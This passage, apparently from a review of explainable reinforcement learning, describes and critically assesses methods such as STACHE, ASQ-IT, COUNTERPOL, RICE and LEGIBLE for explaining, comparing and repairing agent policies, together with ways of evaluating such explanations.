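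Another approach is to forecast the results of each policy and let people choose. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) does this for policymakers weighing public health against economic losses. It calculates the best policy for each of several weightings and simulates the range of results each policy could have. Policymakers can then compare the options without fixing a weighting in advance or being given an explanation of how any policy makes its decisions.

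*Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) reports the most impressive result on explanations and choice, although the study tested choices between outcomes, not policies. Participants repeatedly chose between two candidate solutions to an artificial optimisation problem, each with five inputs and four outputs, and an algorithm used their choices to search for better candidates. The explanations listed which inputs and outputs mattered more for one candidate than for the other. People's choices led to an average score of 1.83 with explanations and 1.69 without. A program that always picks the better option also averaged 1.83.

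The study had only five participants, all AI researchers, and all of them did the task without explanations first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also didn't have to decide what they valued, because Chakraborty and colleagues told them to maximise the sum of the first three outputs. According to the paper, participants could see the outputs, so they could have found the better candidate by adding three numbers. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people choose between policies according to their own aims.

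### What the measured return leaves out

In the Frogger experiment, the better agent was by definition the one with the higher average score. Anyone who can run two agents to make a video summary can usually record their scores too, and then wouldn't need the video to choose between them.

An explanation can also lead people away from the right choice, as the clip of the expert frog hesitating on the logs apparently did. To find out whether explanations do more good than harm, researchers would have to give everyone the measured returns and only some of them the explanation. None of the user studies of policies described above did this.

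Separate measurements also help when there are several objectives. A buyer who knows how often each car crashes and how long its journeys take can weigh safety against speed without an explanation. But the buyer has to know what to measure, and a contrast could be most useful for finding that out. If the clips show one car cutting in sharply in front of lorries, the buyer can then count how often each car does so.

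A contrast can also help when the buyer's conditions differ from those of the test. Suppose Lee's method showed that one car earned higher returns in the test only because it handled icy bridges better. A buyer in a warm country could safely ignore that difference.

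## Finding faults by questioning the policy

A developer often has just one agent and suspects it has a fault. The simplest check is to change the situation and see whether the agent acts differently, as we did when we placed the corridor robots in cell 3. Some methods search for a change that alters the agent's action, while others let people ask for clips of particular behaviour.

### Searching outward from one state

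*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains an action with two sets of states. The *robustness region* contains every state reachable from the original through a series of small changes, none of which changes the action. The *minimal counterfactuals* are the nearest states in which the policy acts differently.

To measure "nearest", the method needs a state made up of separate factors. Some are numerical, such as a coordinate, and others are categorical, such as a colour. The distance between states $s$ and $s'$ is

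$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in C} \mathbb{1}(x_j \neq x'_j)$$

where $x_j$ and $x'_j$ are the values of factor $j$ in the two states, and $N$ and $C$ are the numerical and categorical factors. Numerical factors add the size of their change, and each changed category adds 1. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The search then works as follows:

1. Look up the policy's action in the original state.
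2. Look up its action in each neighbouring state.
3. If the action is the same, add the state to the region and put its neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't search beyond it.
5. Continue, nearest states first, until the queue is empty. The recorded states closest to the original are the minimal counterfactuals.

Suppose a robot on a 3 × 3 grid has to reach the bottom-right square. It goes right in the first two columns and down in the third. Its state also includes a lamp, which has nothing to do with the task. The robot has one fault: in the left-hand square of the middle row, it goes up if the lamp is on. Leaving out the goal, there are eight squares and two lamp settings, or 16 states. A search from the faulty square with the lamp off finds:

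| Distance from the original | States where it goes right | States where it does something else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The region has 11 states, and the only minimal counterfactual is the same square with the lamp on. Without the fault, the region would have 12 states, and the nearest counterfactual would be the square two columns to the right, where the robot has to turn downward. The fault barely changes the region's size, but a developer can identify it directly from the counterfactual, provided they know that the lamp shouldn't matter.

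A shorter version of the search stops once it has checked every state at the distance of the first counterfactual. Here it would look up five states instead of 16, but would find only part of the region.

Both versions look up actions in the policy itself, so any fault they find is in the policy, not in a copy of it.

### Why the states must be discrete and factored

The exact search needs a smallest possible change and a limited number of neighbours. A car's speed is continuous, so it has no smallest change. Rounding to whole kilometres per hour would make the search possible, but it could miss a car that brakes only between 50.2 and 50.8. An image is discrete, but it has thousands of pixels, and making one slightly brighter rarely means anything to a person.

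Even with suitable factors, the result depends on how the user defines them. In Elashkin and Grumberg's taxi task, moving the taxi by one square counts as much as moving the passenger to the other side of town. The search also includes unreachable states, which make up 96 of the task's 500. Beechey and colleagues would call the policy's response to these states meaningless. But the search also covers reachable states that the agent normally avoids, which recordings may not contain.

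### Regions at different stages of training

Elashkin and Grumberg examined the taxi's policy before training, halfway through and at the end. They report regions for two situations:

| Situation | Training | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is with the passenger | None | North, into a wall | 9 |
| Taxi is with the passenger | Half | Pick up | 3 |
| Taxi is with the passenger | Full | Pick up | 3 |
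| Passenger is elsewhere | Half | North, the wrong way | 1 |
| Passenger is elsewhere | Full | South, the right way | 125 |

The three states in the pick-up region differ only in the passenger's destination, which doesn't matter yet. Moving the taxi or the passenger makes the trained policy drive instead of picking up, as it should. In the other situation, the trained taxi keeps heading south in a quarter of all states.

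Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions of actions that require precision and enlarges those of general navigation. Two situations are weak evidence for this pattern, but they show that a region's size is a poor measure of quality. The region for the untrained taxi's crash into a wall was three times as large as the region for the trained taxi's correct pick-up. A taxi that always drove south would have the largest possible region, all 500 states.

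The same caution applies to Elashkin and Grumberg's second test, in which an agent crosses an empty room. In one state, its decision to move forward had a region of only two states, which they call brittle because a little noise could change the action. However, an empty room often has several equally short routes across it, so turning in a neighbouring square may be just as good. A developer would have to compare the returns to tell whether a change is harmful. Elashkin and Grumberg did not test whether people find faults faster with these explanations.

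### Drawing the changed state

For agents that see images, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the search with neural networks that generate a *counterfactual state*, a picture close to the current one in which the agent would act differently. In one example from the game Space Invaders, removing a single enemy changes the action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as the first method for generating counterfactuals for such agents.

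The method has four steps:

1. One network condenses the image into 16 numbers. Its training discourages it from keeping any information about which action the agent will choose.
2. Another network learns to redraw the image from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities, because the 16 numbers lack that information.
3. To make the agent prefer another action $a'$, the method takes a compressed form of the agent's internal representation, $z_0$, and searches for a nearby $z$:

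$$\min_z\ \|z - z_0\|^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(z,a')\bigr)$$

4. The drawing network combines the original 16 numbers with the action probabilities for the new $z$.

In step 3, the first term keeps $z$ close to the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. The method chooses the probabilities first and then draws a picture to match, so the agent might not take $a'$ if it saw the picture. The pictures can also be wrong. One from the game Seaquest contains two submarines, which never happens in the game, and small objects such as bullets sometimes disappear.

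### Spotting an agent that can't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues tested whether such pictures help non-experts find a fault. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from view. The two agents had almost equal average scores, so the scores didn't reveal the fault.

Sixty people watched a video of each agent playing and guessed which one had a malfunction. They then studied ten explanations per agent and guessed again. Half saw generated pictures, and the other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently:

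| Explanation | Correct agent before | Correct agent after | Correct agent and flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
| Real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

No one in either group had identified the specific flaw from the videos. The improvement with generated pictures is unlikely to be mere practice, since the other group had the same practice and did worse. (The paper says at one point that real frames significantly helped people find the faulty agent, but its own counts show a decline.)

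The real frames often differed greatly from the original, with many aliens added or removed. Some also showed the ship in a new position, which hid the flaw. The faulty agent's ship never moved in the generated pictures. For finding this fault, a picture's closeness to the original mattered more than complete realism.

The task was easier than ordinary debugging. People knew that one agent could not see something, and they chose what it was from four objects. At the end, they saw a tally of their own answers about what each agent attended to, and several said it had influenced them most. Olson and colleagues had used a stronger setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its pictures more visible. The fault also suited the method, because a missing object shows up in a picture, while a discount factor that is too low might not.

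### Asking for clips

A counterfactual state doesn't show what happens next. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users describe a stretch of behaviour and then see clips of it. In early trials, people wrote requests in their own words, but requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too vague for a computer, so the final version uses menus.

An expert first defines conditions that a program can check in every recorded frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind a car". The user then chooses how the clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The system translates these choices into *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, a user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another, gets clear of it at some point and finishes in lane 4:

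$$\text{lane 1} \wedge \text{behind} \wedge F\,\neg\text{behind} \wedge FG\,\text{lane 4}$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on".

The program reads a recording forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, and then backwards to find where the clip starts. Suppose six frames show the car in lane 2, in lane 1 behind another car, in lane 1 with a clear road, and then in lanes 2, 3 and 4. The forward search stops at the sixth frame and the backward search stops at the second, so the user sees frames two to six.

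Forty people with no training in logic tried the menus, and Amitai and colleagues analysed the answers of 38. Participants matched queries to clips or descriptions in six questions, each with four possible answers. On four of the questions, about 90% chose the right answer. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

### First guesses and later checks

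Amitai and colleagues then compared queries with HIGHLIGHTS summaries in a debugging task. They built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find this trigger, eight of them with queries and five with a fixed set of 40 summary clips.

Everyone first watched the same two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers. They then used their own tool to check their ideas and gave a final answer. An exact answer earned 3 points, the right trigger among several suggestions earned 2, and a partly correct answer earned 1:

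| | Summary (5 people) | Queries (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger among first suggestions | 4 | 2 |
| Correct final answer | 1 | 4 |
| Average score for first suggestions | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.4 | 1.88 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 47 | 30 |

The summary group did better at first, and the query group overtook it only after checking its guesses. Three people in the summary group suggested the right trigger but dropped it for a broader, partly correct one. They couldn't request the clips that would have shown which was right, and HIGHLIGHTS tended to show the moments just before a crash but not the trigger that led to it. One person in the query group began with a wrong theory about speed and found the trigger after nine queries and 72 clips.

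With only 13 people, both the early lead and the later reversal could easily be due to chance. The summaries also may not have caused the better first suggestions, because both groups based their first suggestions on the same two clips. The groups' tools could have influenced those suggestions only through an earlier exercise. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the summary group may have learned in that exercise to stick to what it saw, while the query group considered a wider range of causes.

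They also propose starting with a summary to get a general idea of the agent and then investigating with queries. This is sensible because a query only helps someone who has an idea of what to look for. Rachum and colleagues likewise plan to allow repeated use of each explanation method in their benchmark of planted faults.

An empty result needs careful interpretation because the system can find only what the recordings contain. If there are no clips of a car braking for a pedestrian, the car may be unable to brake for pedestrians, or it may never have encountered one.

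### A warning before the return falls

Developers also need to know when to start asking questions, and the return may tell them too late. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, looked for earlier signs in agents that attack simulated company networks, which security teams use to test their defences. One such sign is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions:

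$$H = -\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log_2 \pi(s,a)$$

The entropy is 2 bits when four actions are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

Goel and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on a network of 500 machines. For the first 18 episodes, the agent's entropy stayed high and its return improved. Between about episodes 19 and 25, the entropy fell almost to zero while the return was still rising. The return then collapsed and did not recover. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent's preferred action was always to connect to a Git service, which programmers use to store code.

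This evidence comes from one training set-up, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the fall in entropy caused the collapse. Entropy also falls when training succeeds, as Goel and colleagues note. In the corridor, for example, "always go right" has zero entropy and is the best policy. The repeated action is also inconclusive, because the paper describes connecting to Git as low-value in one place and critical in another. A sudden drop in entropy is therefore a reason to look more closely, perhaps by checking whether the agent still responds to changes in its situation.

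A second warning sign had a clearer cause. In the two largest networks, agents trained with *prioritised replay*, a technique that repeats surprising experiences more often, had prediction errors that stayed high for longer and ended with lower returns than agents trained without it. The errors suggested that training kept returning to experiences that were no longer useful, but comparing the two kinds of agent showed which setting to change.

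### From one state to the whole policy

A STACHE search from cell 2 of the corridor might not distinguish the two faulty robots. The robot with the low discount factor goes right in cell 3, so that cell is its nearest counterfactual. For the robot with clipped rewards, left and right are equally good in cell 3. The two searches give identical results if it happens to go right there, but if it goes left, its nearest counterfactual is cell 4 and the developer can tell the robots apart.

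The search also doesn't reveal that going left in cell 2 is a mistake, since it shows only where the action changes. A policy can respond sensibly to every change around one state and still fail elsewhere. In the taxi task, a developer could search from all 500 states, but would then have up to 500 regions to read. In a larger task, the developer has to choose which states to search from and may miss the one with the fault.

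Answers to queries are also a weak basis for choosing between policies. ASQ-IT shows up to four matching clips at a time, picked at random, so a policy that crashed once in the recordings could at first look much like one that crashed a thousand times. It already searches the whole library, so it could also report the number of matches. If the recordings were typical of the buyer's own journeys, that number would be more useful than the clips for comparing two cars.

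## Repairing or improving a policy with its explanation

Some methods use an explanation of a policy to produce a better policy. Papers on these methods tend to claim both that the return rose and that people can now see what was wrong. Extra training often raises an agent's return by itself, so the first claim needs a comparison with an agent that had the same training, or the same access to the environment, but no explanation. The second claim needs a test with people.

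### The smallest change that reaches a target

Counterfactual states change the agent's situation. Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, change the policy instead. Their method, COUNTERPOL, starts with a policy and a target return and looks for the most similar policy that earns that return. A target above the current return shows how the agent could improve, and one below it shows what would make the agent worse. The method solves

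$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \bigl|J_{\pi} - R_{\text{target}}\bigr| + k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $J_\pi$ is the expected return of the new policy $\pi$, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, and $k$ sets how much similarity counts. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the original's. In a single state it is

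$$\sum_a \pi_0(s,a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

and COUNTERPOL averages it over the states the agent visits. Suppose a car brakes with a probability of 0.9 and accelerates with a probability of 0.1. Changing both to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.37, and swapping them gives 1.76.

In practice, this term can hold the policy so close to the original that it never reaches the target. COUNTERPOL therefore replaces $\pi_0$ with the current policy after every five or ten updates. This lets the policy reach distant targets, but makes it less certain that the change is minimal, because each step is small but nothing limits their total. Deshmukh and colleagues report the returns and the number of updates, but not how far the new policies are from the originals.

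Many agents learn in much the same way in the first place. Trust-region methods, such as TRPO and its simpler relative PPO, improve a policy in steps and limit how far each step can move from the previous policy $\pi_i$. With a penalty in place of a strict limit, each step solves

$$\pi_{i+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ J_{\pi} - \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$$

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that COUNTERPOL does the same if its target is the maximum possible return. No policy can exceed the maximum, so the gap to the target is always $R_{\text{target}} - J_\pi$, and shrinking the gap means raising the return. For lower targets, their update formula implies that each update raises the return when it is below the target, just as ordinary training would, and lowers it when it is above. Improving a policy with COUNTERPOL therefore amounts to trust-region training that stops early.

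Deshmukh and colleagues take this to mean that trust-region training can be seen as a search for an explanation. But by that standard, every PPO run produces explanations, and these haven't helped people understand the resulting agents.

### Is a second network an explanation?

Deshmukh and colleagues tested COUNTERPOL on five standard tasks. In the three simplest (CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum), they gave three versions of each agent three target returns each. All 27 resulting average returns were within the permitted distance of their targets. For example, one CartPole agent's return fell from 500 to 56, 246 and 452 when the targets were 50, 250 and 450. The algorithm stops only once the return is close enough to the target, so these figures mainly show that it reached the permitted range every time.

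They also report that targets nearer the agent's original return took fewer updates, but their figures include an exception. Lowering a CartPole agent's return from 368 to 250 took 1,340 rounds of updates on average, while lowering it to 50 took 108.

The other two tasks were more complex. In LunarLander, the original agent had a return of about 50, and the new policies behaved as follows:

| Target return | Behaviour |
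|---|---|
| Original, about 50 | Starts slowly, drops quickly after halfway, lands near the right-hand flag |
| 100 | Descends steadily, lands slightly further left |
| 150 | Descends steadily and slows down for the landing |
| 0 | Starts fast, falls freely, lands outside the flags |
| −50 | Lands even further to the right |

In Bipedal Walker, the original agent knelt on its right leg and strode with its left. With a target of 150 it walked faster and more upright, and with a target of 50 it knelt more, dragged itself along and sometimes fell.

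COUNTERPOL outputs a second neural network, which is as hard to read as the first. Deshmukh and colleagues watched both agents and put the difference into words themselves, which gave useful advice such as "descend steadily and land further left". They ran no tests with other people. The two networks become an explanation only when someone, or a method such as DISAGREEMENTS, presents the difference in a form that people can follow and check.

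The differences between a policy and its COUNTERPOL counterfactual may be an unusually good starting point for improving the policy. Two agents that learned separately differ in many ways that don't affect their returns. COUNTERPOL penalises unnecessary changes, so the differences that remain are more likely to matter, although replacing $\pi_0$ along the way makes this less certain. Still, a video doesn't show whether the steadier descent or the new landing spot earned the lander its extra 50 points. To find out, a developer would have to make one change without the other.

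### More training from critical states

EDGE and StateMask raised win rates by only a few points when their inventors used them for repairs. *RICE* also resumes training from critical states, but mixes them with ordinary starting points and rewards the agent for exploring:

1. With probability $p$, run the original policy for an episode, use a mask like StateMask's to pick the most critical state, and start from there. Otherwise, start in the usual way.
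2. Continue training with PPO and add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$R' = R + \lambda\,\bigl|f(s') - \hat{f}(s')\bigr|^2$$

Here $f$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $\hat{f}$ is another network that learns to predict the output of $f$ for the next state $s'$. The predictions are poor in states the agent has rarely seen, so the bonus is large there and shrinks as the agent visits those states more often.

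Setting $p$ to 0.25 or 0.5 worked best. Agents overfit to the critical states when every episode started from one, and results were also poor when no episode did.

*RICE* includes the controls that most such papers lack. One group of agents simply continued training with PPO. Another had the full *RICE* treatment, except that it restarted from randomly chosen states that the policy had visited:

| Task | Before | More PPO | Random states | Critical states |
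|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 |

In the first four tasks, which involve simulated robots, random states gave 86% to 94% of the improvement that critical states gave, so the explanation added little. In network defence, random states made the agent worse, and in driving they gave only about a fifth of the improvement. These results are good evidence that choosing the right states can matter. StateMask's original way of resuming training reduced the return in both tasks.

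Switching to a different training algorithm can also help. A Hopper agent trained with SAC remained stuck when SAC training continued, but switching to PPO let it make progress.

*RICE* selects critical states, which are not the same as the states where the agent makes mistakes. It drops the absolute value that let StateMask mark blunders as critical, in order to simplify training. It assumes instead that a random action is never better on average than the policy's own, which is false wherever the agent blunders. The paper itself mentions that the agent may already take the best action in a critical state, so practising there achieves little.

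*RICE* passes the selected states straight to the training algorithm, so no person needs to look at them. It supports the claim that returns rose, but it doesn't test whether anyone understood why. The method requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state, and its mask helps only if the policy already reaches most of the states a good policy would visit.

### Passing key decisions to a new agent

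An explanation of one agent can also help train another. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) use an agent that combines a neural network with a small memory of individual states whose values the network predicts badly. When the agent reaches a state close to a stored one, it relies more on the memory than on the network.

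After training, Blakeman and Mareschal run a test episode and list the memories that supplied more than half of a value estimate, along with the actions the agent took. This gives a short sequence of states and actions, such as the turns on a route through a grid. They call these key decisions, but the choice of action may not matter in a state that is hard to predict. A robot in front of a locked box may be unable to predict what is inside and still have only one sensible action, opening it.

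New agents then received the list. Whenever one came close to a listed state, it took the listed action and adopted the listed value. In two grid worlds, those given a fully trained agent's list solved the task in about 250 episodes. Lists from earlier in training also sped up learning but usually lowered final performance, because the new agents copied decisions that the original agent hadn't finished improving.

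A control group of agents received the same number of memories, drawn at random from those used in the test episode. In the grids, this group did only slightly worse than the group with the selected list, and much better than agents with no list. Most of the benefit there must have come from having some of the trained agent's memories, regardless of which ones. The selection mattered far more in Mountain Car, where the random list gave a substantially lower average return.

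In Mountain Car, 50 agents with an explanation earned more on average than 50 without, but the best agents in each group performed about equally well. As Blakeman and Mareschal point out, the explanation made agents more likely to find a policy that was already known, not a better one. The explanation was a list taken from the best of the original 50 agents, so every new agent benefited from the search all 50 had done. Someone who only wants another good agent could copy the best one's network. The list is more useful if the new agent works differently, and it helped agents trained with A2C, which lack the kind of memory the original agents had.

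Blakeman and Mareschal conclude that the explanations can be "understood and utilized" by a new agent, but the experiments show only that the agents used them. The lists are short enough for people to read, and the ones in the paper look sensible, but no one tested whether they help a person predict or correct an agent.

### Turning a rule through 90 degrees

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that produces human-readable explanations of an agent's policy and uses them to correct the agent. LEGIBLE first runs the policy for 600 episodes and searches for rules that describe it. A positive rule gives an action that the agent takes in certain conditions, and a negative rule gives one that it avoids. For example, a Pac-Man agent avoids going north if there is a wall to the north. LEGIBLE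 keeps a rule only if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of cases.

An agent that has learned this about north may not have learned it about east. To check, LEGIBLE uses *metamorphic relations*, an idea from software testing for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, defines such a relation for a program $P$ and inputs $x$ and $y$ as

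$$r_i(x,y) \;\Rightarrow\; r_o\bigl(P(x),P(y)\bigr)$$

In other words, if the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. If someone turns a photograph of a cat upside down, a program that recognises cats should still find one. A broken relation proves that something is wrong, but an intact one doesn't prove that the program is right, since an agent that walks into walls in all four directions is perfectly consistent. (Tappler and colleagues believe they are the first to test policies this way, but *Gimitest* cites examples from 2022 and 2023.)

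In Pac-Man, the relation is a turn of 90 degrees, so the rule about walls to the north gives three more, one for each other direction. LEGIBLE then runs the agent again and enforces the rules. If exactly one positive rule applies, LEGIBLE takes that rule's action. Otherwise, it blocks the actions that negative rules forbid and lets the network choose among the rest. If the return rises significantly, the agent had a weakness that the rules correct. In one level, the return rose when LEGIBLE blocked moves into a wall where there was also no food. The agent had learned narrower versions of this rule, with extra conditions.

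Here the same short sentence is both the explanation and the repair, and the repair applies to the agent itself, whereas Bastani and colleagues repaired their tree. But the relations have to be true. In driving, LEGIBLE assumes that rules for changing to the left lane also hold for the right, which would be wrong for a car that earns a reward for staying in the right-hand lane.

### Where the 273% comes from

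LEGIBLE finally combines the rule sets that helped, keeping each one only if it raises the return further. Tappler and colleagues report that this improved the return by up to 273%. They tested five DQN agents per task and compared them with agents that had trained for twice as long:

| Task | Original | Twice the training | With rules | Gain from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 | 24% |
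| Pac-Man, small, no capsules | 450.6 | 447.9 | 635.7 | 41% |
| Pac-Man, medium | 1,339.6 | 1,371.4 | 1,601.1 | 20% |
| Pac-Man, medium, no capsules | 840.9 | 789.4 | 1,050.2 | 25% |
| Pac-Man, original | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 | 27% |
| Pac-Man, original, no capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 | 52% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 165% |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 303% |
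| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 21% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 10% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | 115% |

The largest gain was in the fast version of the highway task. The paper reports it as 273% in one place and 274% in another, but the average returns give 303%. The difference may arise because the paper averaged the five agents' separate percentages. Such a large gain is not typical, since the gain was between 10% and 52% in eight of the 11 tasks.

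The agents with rules did better in every task than agents given twice the training, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. In the fast highway task, doubling the training raised the return by 54%, but the return of the agents with rules was still 2.6 times as high as that of the agents trained for longer.

The record gain in the fast highway task may not have come from understanding the policy. For each agent in this task, LEGIBLE tried about 120 rule sets for 100 episodes each and kept those that worked. A search through random rules might also have found good ones. Tappler and colleagues tested random rules of similar length and number, but only for finding weaknesses. In the fast highway task, 20% of the random rule sets revealed a weakness, against 12% of LEGIBLE's. Random rules also did better in the ordinary highway task and in merging, but worse in the other eight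 tasks. No one combined the successful random rules to see how far they would raise the return, so the record gain has no control.

Some of the weaknesses may also be false alarms. At the significance threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of rule sets that make no difference would pass by chance, and only 5% of LEGIBLE's rule sets passed in the ordinary highway task.

The paper's clearest explanation of a fault concerns agents that LEGIBLE can't easily repair. Tappler and colleagues had noticed that Pac-Man agents trained with PPO chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. In the small level, ghost features appeared about as often in these agents' rules as in those of DQN agents (78% against 82%). But whether a ghost was scared, and therefore safe to eat, appeared in only 21% of the PPO agents' rules, against 60% for DQN. This gives a developer a plausible reason for the recklessness,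 but enforcing rules doesn't work well for PPO agents, so the developer would need another method to correct it.

A language model can also revise a policy after analysing its behaviour. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), a robot's first policy for opening a door was based on the assumption that the hand should move in a straight line, which made the hand drift upwards. The first revision added an arc towards the handle but didn't pull it, and later revisions could approach the handle and pull it. In another test, the refined policy did 15% better than the unrefined one when both learned by imitation. The revisions are easy to follow, but the test measured performance, not whether a person could have predicted the fault or found the repair.

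### Letting players correct the agent

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) have people repair the policy. Their agent plays a copy of the video game *Super Mario Bros*. A player can pause the game and ask why the agent took an action, or why it didn't take another. The answer is a sentence with a fixed pattern: because two features have certain values, the action is safe or dangerous, and the agent takes it to achieve a goal such as making progress. To correct the agent, the player edits the features, the action and the goal in that sentence.

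The system then turns the edited sentence into a patch:

1. Create a small training area that matches the chosen features, and make the chosen goal the only source of reward.
2. Take the suggested action for the first few steps. After that, follow the existing policy but take a random action 20% of the time, and raise this by five percentage points after every failure.
3. Stop once the agent has reached the goal three times, and calculate a new policy from what it experienced.
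4. Use the new policy in every state with the chosen features.

This takes between five and 30 seconds, so players can quickly see whether their correction worked.

The explanations are rougher than they sound. The two features after "because" are the ones that appear most often when the agent takes the same action in states of similar value, so they may have no influence on the decision. The system also puts probabilities into words and calls anything up to 10% "impossible", which can hide risks a player might want to know about, such as a jump that kills Mario one time in ten.

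Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning tried the system, eight of them with a background in computer science. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had designed a level in which the agent failed at three points. It ran into enemies whenever there were coins above it, hit a platform while trying to jump on an enemy, and jumped in circles in front of a trapped enemy. Twelve participants got the agent through the level, and eight of the 13 made every change they wanted. Fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average.

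Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to remove the faults by adjusting the rewards and training eight new agents, which took three to seven hours each. Six of the agents overcame two of the faults but still ran into enemies below coins, and the other two overcame none. The interactive system was therefore faster and more successful in this comparison, which its inventors carried out themselves.

But no group had the editing menus without the explanations, so people might have done just as well by only watching the agent fail and specifying a better action. When asked which parts of the explanation they preferred, most chose the action and the goal, which they also used to enter their corrections. The change that would make the agent take the suggested action was also popular, though it served only as explanation, and 39% of answers about the contrasts named it.

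Participants judged how effective the explanations were for diagnosis, but the study didn't test whether participants had found the causes. Even Arzate Cruz and Igarashi were unsure of the causes. Based on their experiment with the rewards, they suspect that the agent ran into enemies because it had learned an inaccurate model of the game, and that badly chosen rewards caused the other two faults. They say they still need a way to understand why bugs occur and how the patches fix them.

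Whether a patch works can depend on the cause of the fault. Suppose a user makes both faulty robots in the two-treasure corridor go right in cell 2 and changes nothing else. The robot with the low discount factor already goes right from cell 3, so it now reaches the large treasure. The robot with clipped rewards has no preference in cell 3. If it happens to go left there, it returns to cell 2, where the patch sends it right again, so it never reaches either treasure.

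## Testing whether one explanation serves several purposes

Most of the papers described so far report that their method works, but they measure different things. Some measure how satisfied people are, some how often a surrogate agrees with the network, and others how much the return rises. Few compare their method directly with another. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, 55 (23%) compared their explanations with another method's, and 55 (not necessarily the same ones) included a user study. The count stops at papers from 2024, so both practices may have become more common since.

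Researchers also disagree about what makes a measure objective. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which found no consensus on how to measure explainability, uses "objective" for measures that need no human feedback, such as the agent's rewards. Gyevnar and Towers use it for measures of what people do with an explanation rather than what they say about it. A paper that reports an "objective evaluation" may therefore not have tested its explanations on people.

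### Four ideas of understanding

Rachum and colleagues point out that every test of an explanation assumes some answer to the question of what it means to understand. They find three answers in existing work and add their own:

| Test | What it measures | Idea of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | How people rate the explanation | People understand if they feel that they do |
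| Fidelity | How closely a simpler model matches the policy | Understanding means having a simpler model that gives similar results |
| Prediction | Whether people can say what the agent will do | Understanding means being able to predict |
| Repair | How well the agent performs after someone tries to fix it | Understanding means being able to fix what breaks |

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the 100-state example, a surrogate with 99% fidelity earned no reward. "Raise the discount factor" is all a developer needs to repair the short-sighted corridor robot, but it wouldn't help a bystander predict where the robot will go next.

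Fidelity and prediction both concern what the agent does, but prediction also depends on how well people follow the explanation. An explanation with higher fidelity can therefore leave people worse at predicting the agent. Suppose a short decision tree agrees with the agent in 90% of states, and people follow it correctly 95% of the time. Ignoring cases where someone misreads the tree but still guesses right, they predict the agent correctly in 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. A longer tree agrees with the agent in 99% of states, but people follow it correctly only 70% of the time, so they predict the agent correctly in only about 69% of cases.

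None of the four tests measures whether an explanation helps people choose between agents. Testing that requires people to make such a choice, as they did in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments. Researchers could claim that a method serves all three purposes only if the same explanation passed a prediction test, a choice test and a repair test.

### Asking people to predict

Gyevnar and Towers want explanations to have *actionability*, by which they mean the ability to change what people do. They propose five measures for debugging:

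| Measure | Question for participants | Main drawback |
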